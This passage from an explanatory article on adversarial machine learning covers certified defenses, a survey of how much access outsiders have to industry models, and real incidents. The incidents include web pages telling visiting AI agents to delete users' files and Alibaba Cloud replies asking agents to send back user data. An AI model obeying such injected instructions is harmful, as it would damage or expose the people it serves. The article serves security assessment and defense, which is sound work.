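Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. For example, 99% of a bell curve lies below 2.326 standard deviations above its center, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.326. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01,

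R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16.

The formula is easiest to understand with two labels and a flat boundary at distance d from the picture. A noisy copy crosses the boundary only if the noise moves it more than d in that direction, so the share of copies that stay on the right side is Φ(d/σ). If 99% stay and σ is 0.5, d must be 2.326 × 0.5, or 1.16. An attacker who moves the picture that far reaches the boundary, where half the noisy copies get each label. A real network's boundary has a complicated shape, but the proof shows that no shape is worse for the defender than a flat one.

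With brightness measured from 0 to 255, a radius of 1.16 is about 297, six times the length of the tailored change that fools an ordinary network on a typical photograph. But if the attacker changes all 150,000 numbers in a photograph equally, a length of 297 allows a change of less than one brightness level in each. Attackers are commonly allowed to change each number by up to 8 levels, and changing every number by 8 gives a length of about 3,100, roughly ten times the radius.

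The system can only estimate pA and pB by sampling, so the certificate holds with high probability, not with certainty. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the developer can be 99.9% confident that pA is at least 99.3%, which gives a radius of 1.23. A radius of 3 with the same noise would take about seven billion copies, all with the same label. Stronger noise gives a larger radius for the same pA and pB, but it also makes the pictures harder to classify.

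With randomized smoothing, the attacker may know the parameters, σ and the whole procedure, but can't know the noise in advance because the system draws new noise each time. Kerckhoffs's principle allows this kind of secret. Fu and colleagues group randomized smoothing with defenses that often rely on hidden gradients, but its certificate doesn't depend on any attack failing.

The certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same, and that answer may be wrong. It doesn't cover changes larger than R, such as a rotation or a large sticker, even if a person would consider them harmless. It also applies to the network as trained, so a backdoored network can still have a certificate if the backdoor's trigger is a change larger than R. A prompt injection usually adds whole sentences to the input, so the changed input falls outside any small radius around the original text.

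### Limiting what a fooled model can do

Developers can also assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, and limit what the model can do when that happens. For example, some assistants decide which tools to use before they read any untrusted text. If the user asks for a summary of a web page, the assistant plans to fetch the page and summarize it. An instruction hidden in the page can't add a step that sends an email, even if the attacker knows the entire design.

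Nasr and colleagues did not test designs of this kind, such as CaMeL, because their attacks were certain to fail in most of the scenarios. They add that these designs work only for a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce what an assistant can do. For example, an assistant can't make its plan first if it has to read an email to find out what the user wants.

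## How often do real systems and real attackers meet these conditions?

Researchers who test an attack choose what the attacker may see, send and change, but the company that runs a deployed system makes those choices in practice. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 271 people who build AI systems in industry to find out how much access outsiders get. They recruited participants in the spring and summer of 2023 through social media and online groups for AI practitioners. About half had models in production, and a third worked for companies with fewer than 50 employees.

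### What outsiders can reach

Grosse and colleagues listed what each of the six most studied kinds of attack requires. They then asked participants whether an outsider could access the training data, send inputs to the model, see its outputs or obtain the model itself. The table gives the share of participants whose answers met each attack's requirements, with adversarial examples split into two rows.

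| Attack | What the outsider must reach | Share of systems |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Training data and the finished model's inputs | 4.7% |
| Adversarial examples, white-box | Inputs and the model itself | 4.1% |
| Adversarial examples, black-box | Inputs | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |
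| Property inference | The model itself | 4.8% |

A quarter of the participants skipped at least one of these questions, so the true shares may be somewhat higher. But the figure for poisoning could be too high, because outsiders who can read training data can't always change it.

Every attack was possible against some systems, but most owners kept the model and the training data private. The most common arrangement (32.8%) let outsiders only send inputs and see outputs. The second most common (25.1%) gave them no access at all.

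Of the systems, 36.5% allowed no queries, 15.5% allowed fewer than 100, only 13.3% had a limit above 100, and 15.6% allowed any number. Grosse and colleagues compared these limits with 11 papers on black-box attacks, and the attacks in eight of them needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. They conclude that researchers assume attackers can make too many queries.

The mismatch matters less than it seems, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows a million. Based on the combined answers, up to 44% of the systems would allow an attack that takes a few dozen queries, 24% would allow one that takes 1,000, and about 16% would allow even the 2.7 million queries of Ilyas and colleagues' label-only attack.

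The survey is less reassuring about poisoning than the 6.6% figure alone. Of the participants who said that outsiders couldn't reach their training data, at least 42% took some of that data from public sources, where outsiders could have altered it beforehand. Grosse and colleagues note that most papers on poisoning and backdoors assumed that the attacker controls 10% to 30% of the data, a level of control that was rare in practice. But the study with 250 documents showed that some backdoors need far less.

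More than half of the participants worked with inputs of 10 to 1,000 features. On such inputs, knowing the gradient's signs gives an attacker only about a 3- to 32-fold advantage, far less than on a photograph. Much of the research on images therefore overstates how much this knowledge would help against a typical company's model.

The answers are self-reported, date from 2023, and come mostly from practitioners in Europe and North America. Grosse and colleagues also excluded people who worked only with services such as ChatGPT. Assistants built on someone else's chatbot are much more common now, and they often read whatever content strangers give them.

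### Do real attackers compute gradients?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue that people who attack AI systems for gain use simple tactics because they are cheap and still work. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved gradients.

The researchers then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to check whether a web page imitates a well-known brand. The detector passes pages it cannot classify with confidence to human analysts. According to Vassilev and colleagues, 100 of 4,600 such pages were adversarial examples. Most of the others were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers' own slides give 9,000 uncertain pages for July 2022, so the two counts probably cover different sets.

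The attackers used crude tricks. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), which reused the 100 pages, lists cropping on 20 of them, a missing logo on 13, background patterns on 8 and masking on 3. Without a logo, a detector that recognizes banks by their logos has little evidence for identifying the bank. The criminal needs to know only that such detectors rely on logos, which is easy to guess.

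This is good evidence that crude tricks work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses better ones. Two researchers inferred each trick by looking at the page, and only the criminals could confirm it. The sample also favors clumsy attacks, because analysts saw only the pages that the detector classified with low confidence. The detector would have classified a well-optimized page as harmless with high confidence, so nobody would have looked at it. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that real attackers may compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)".

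One of their other cases, Facebook's spam filter, shows why an attacker might not bother attacking the model. The filter has four layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries, and few messages reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The filter's response is also delayed, so a spammer may not learn which message triggered it or that a model was involved. In the survey's terms, the spammer can send inputs, but the outputs are hard to read.

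The number of queries is also a poor measure of the time and effort an attack takes. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing and used no attack algorithm. Someone who earns money from phishing might well prefer the faster method.

For network intrusion detectors, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim that there is no concrete evidence of attackers using gradients. Outsiders normally can't query these detectors, and the features depend on one another, so blind changes to the traffic are more practical than gradient attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) says an attacker could keep the structure of a gradient attack but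 try random changes instead of computed ones, which would take more attempts but wouldn't require the model's parameters.

### Altered road signs and commercial cars

Stickers that make a camera miss a stop sign are probably the best-known adversarial attack. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether such attacks work on cars that people can buy. They drove four 2023 and 2024 car models from popular brands toward altered signs at 5 miles an hour on the roof of a parking garage.

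The study used the three published attacks that had already transferred between research models in physical tests, and prepared each on two public object detectors. Of the four cars tested, one recognized only stop signs, two recognized only speed limit signs, and one recognized both, which made five pairings of car and sign. With three attacks and two detectors, there were 30 combinations, and the study ran each one three times.

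Two of the 30 combinations worked every time and the rest never did, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models. Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from the same car, which still recognized altered speed-limit signs. The attack with the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars, although its designers had reported success against a commercial vehicle.

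Three failures in a row are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 63%, so the result for any single combination is weak evidence. But 84 of the 90 runs failed, which shows that a high transfer rate between research models is a poor predictor of success on the road.

Wang and colleagues found one likely reason. They showed a sign to each parked car for a second, hid it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might recognize it. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of working at each, it succeeds overall with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

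If a car remembers the signs it detects, an attacker who wants it to see a sign that isn't there needs it to make only one mistake. If the attack has a 10% chance of working at each of ten moments, the car registers the false sign 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). But when Wang and colleagues accounted for this memory, the success rates of some attacks that hide real signs fell from the published 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even though the attacker had full access to the model.

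But memory of signs doesn't explain which cars resisted the attacks. The car without it withstood all six attacks tried on it, while the car that two attacks fooled has it. Differences between the cars' networks and the public surrogates probably mattered at least as much. All the attacks were prepared in advance, with no feedback from the target. Someone who owned the same model could put up a sign, watch the dashboard and try again, which is slow but requires no access beyond ordinary use of the car.

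### Masks, wigs and borrowed faces

The largest documented case involves ID.me, whose face recognition service several US states used to check people who claimed unemployment benefits during the COVID pandemic. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, held up pictures or videos of someone else, or used deepfakes, which are computer-generated imitations of a real person. None of these methods required the attackers to do any mathematics. In 2022, federal prosecutors said that a New Jersey man had used wigs to get fake driver's licenses past the service as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

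A mask is an adversarial example in the broad sense, but it changes the whole face, so it doesn't fit the formula that limits the size of the perturbation. A person alone in front of a webcam doesn't have to keep any part of their face unchanged.

This person also doesn't need to know the architecture, the training data or the score. They know that the system compares a face with the photograph on a document, so they know what to imitate. They learn whether they passed or failed, and they can try again under another name. Making a deepfake takes more skill, but that skill is in imitating faces and doesn't require knowledge of ID.me's model.

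The 80,000 attempts are only the ones ID.me noticed, so they can't be used to work out how often the tricks succeeded. The count may leave out the tricks that worked best.

### Incidents and demonstrations

Collections of "real-world" attacks often mix crimes with experiments. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed such cases, most of them from ATLAS, a public catalog kept by the nonprofit MITRE. In some, academics had attacked a production system without malice, and it was unclear who would want to carry out the same attack maliciously. Vassilev and colleagues also distinguish research demonstrations from real attacks. Researchers have evaded Cylance's malware detector and, by training a surrogate model, Proofpoint's email filter, but neither demonstration led to attacks in the wild.

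Most of the recent incidents involve prompt injection. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages, for known injections. Many of the first hits were false alarms, such as articles explaining what prompt injection is. SecurityWeek reports that the remaining hits were pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, tricks to rank higher in search results, helpful guidance and some malicious attacks.

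One group of web pages told any visiting AI assistant to delete all the files on its user's computer. According to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, Google thought this was unlikely to work and found little sign of the advanced methods described in recent research. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but this percentage doesn't show how common they are, since a rise from 50 pages to 66 would give the same figure as a rise from 5,000 to 6,600.

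In December 2026, a developer in China noticed that Alibaba Cloud was answering ordinary requests with instructions for the AI agent that had sent them. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the agent was supposed to send back the user's login name, the computer's public address, the agent's task and operating instructions, and the name of the model it ran on. An attacker who knew the model would know what to use as a surrogate. Alibaba Cloud called the instructions a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop sending them. The developer did not provide the information, and there is no sign that any agent did.

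Other reports give less evidence. *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (Walsh, 2026) mentions white-on-white text in a US court filing, a trick that websites once used on search engines. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools to inject instructions into AI agents, which suggests they are interested in these attacks but doesn't show that the attacks succeed.

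| Case | Who did it | Knowledge of the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face checks, 2020 | People claiming benefits | None needed | Over 80,000 detected attempts |
| Phishing pages, 2022 | Criminals | A guess about logos | Detector unsure about 100 pages |
| Instructions on web pages, 2025–26 | Mostly pranksters and experimenters | None needed | Damage unknown |
| Alibaba Cloud's replies, 2026 | The cloud company | None needed | No agent known to have complied |
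| Proofpoint's email filter | Researchers | Surrogate trained by the attackers | Evaded |
| Traffic signs | Researchers | Public surrogates | 2 of 30 combinations worked |

In the four incidents, the people responsible needed a way to send the system input and a rough idea of what it does. Only the researchers prepared their attacks on a surrogate.

For its 2026 list of the ten greatest risks to applications built on language models, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents and classified 6,639 of them, according to the software vendor Respan. The incident data counted for a quarter of the ranking, and a vote among practitioners counted for the rest. Coker (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that prompt injection came first but would not have made the list on incidents alone.

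OWASP says few successful injections reach a public database because companies work hard to stop these attacks. This is plausible, but there would also be few recorded cases if hardly anyone attempted them.

### Why past rarity is weak evidence

A victim may never learn that an attack used gradients, because the resulting error looks like any other mistake the model makes. For example, an automated photo moderator lets forbidden pictures through by accident every day, so one altered to evade it would not stand out. Databases that depend on public reports will therefore miss many such attacks, if they happen.

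Only 4.1% of the systems in the survey met the requirements for a white-box attack, but 48.1% of the participants said they fine-tune third-party models. A participant who keeps a fine-tuned model private would truthfully answer that outsiders can't get it, even if anyone can download the original model. An attacker can then use the public model as a ready-made surrogate, although the fine-tuning may weaken the attack.

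Language models also read far more untrusted material than older classifiers did. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) describes assistants that draw on many data sources for one request, and warns that an injection may work without any input from the user. Each source that outsiders can write to gives an attacker another way to supply input to the model.

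Expertise is also becoming less of an obstacle. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents with access to a library of published methods have written white-box attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones.

This doesn't mean that gradient attacks are about to become common. Criminals crop logos because cropping works, and they have no reason to try anything harder until it stops working. The lack of recorded gradient attacks is better explained by how easy the alternatives are than by how well systems would withstand gradient attacks. If a system's owner blocks the easy tricks, some attackers will probably move on to the next easiest method, which may be an attack prepared on a public model.

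### Breaking in instead

For some attackers, the next easiest method is an ordinary intrusion. Smith and Ingram (2025) argue in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that hacking the software around a model is often more practical than a mathematical attack on the model. Someone who controls the photo company's server can change the model's parameters, flood the moderators with false alarms or switch the check off, without disguising a picture.

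Unlike gradient attacks, these intrusions are clearly documented. In late 2022, attackers uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a library that many developers use to train networks. The standard installer downloaded the fake instead of the real component, and the fake collected usernames, network addresses and files from the developers' machines. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Loading one could run the attacker's code.

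However, Smith and Ingram's comparison assumes that the attacker already has access to the computers, and getting that access may be the hard part. The photo service's customer has no password to steal and can upload a picture more easily than they can trick an employee. Anyone can use the upload form, so an attack through it doesn't require breaking in. An adversarial input is probably easier than breaking in for this customer, but probably not for a criminal group that already breaks into companies.

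Each kind of attack can also enable the other. An intruder who copies the parameters gains white-box access and can prepare adversarial inputs on their own machines long after the company has fixed the vulnerability. An injected instruction can let an intruder in through an agent that has access to a terminal or a database.

### What an owner can check

The photo company can begin by listing every route through which outsiders' data reaches its models. Besides the upload form, the list should include public training data, documents that a model retrieves, and replies from other companies' services, since the instructions from Alibaba Cloud arrived through an official tool. For each route, the company should find out who can use it, how often, and what the model can do with what it reads. Coker reports that OWASP also recommends limiting the model's permissions. The company shouldn't assume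 that its staff's expertise has already taken care of this, because in Grosse and colleagues' survey, practitioners who knew more about AI security did not give outsiders measurably less access.

The second thing to check is what the system reveals. An employee can open an ordinary customer account, submit test pictures and record everything that comes back, including scores, explanations and error messages. If the social network removes a photograph within a minute, the person who posted it has received label feedback even though the service sent no reply. The employee can also put Parikh's or Pasquini and colleagues' identifying questions to any chatbot the company runs, to see whether the answers reveal which model it runs on.

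The company also needs to know which public models its systems derive from, including the encoders inside larger models, and how much it has retrained each one. Smith and Ingram recommend verifying downloaded models with checksums or digital signatures and loading them first in an isolated environment. The company can then prepare attacks on the same public models and submit the results to the finished service. It should use several surrogate models, because attacks prepared on only one may transfer badly. Testing the network alone could overstate or understate the risk, as happened with the cars that remember signs. The test should also include pictures that have simply been cropped, masked or blurred, since these take minutes to make and have already worked on a commercial detector.
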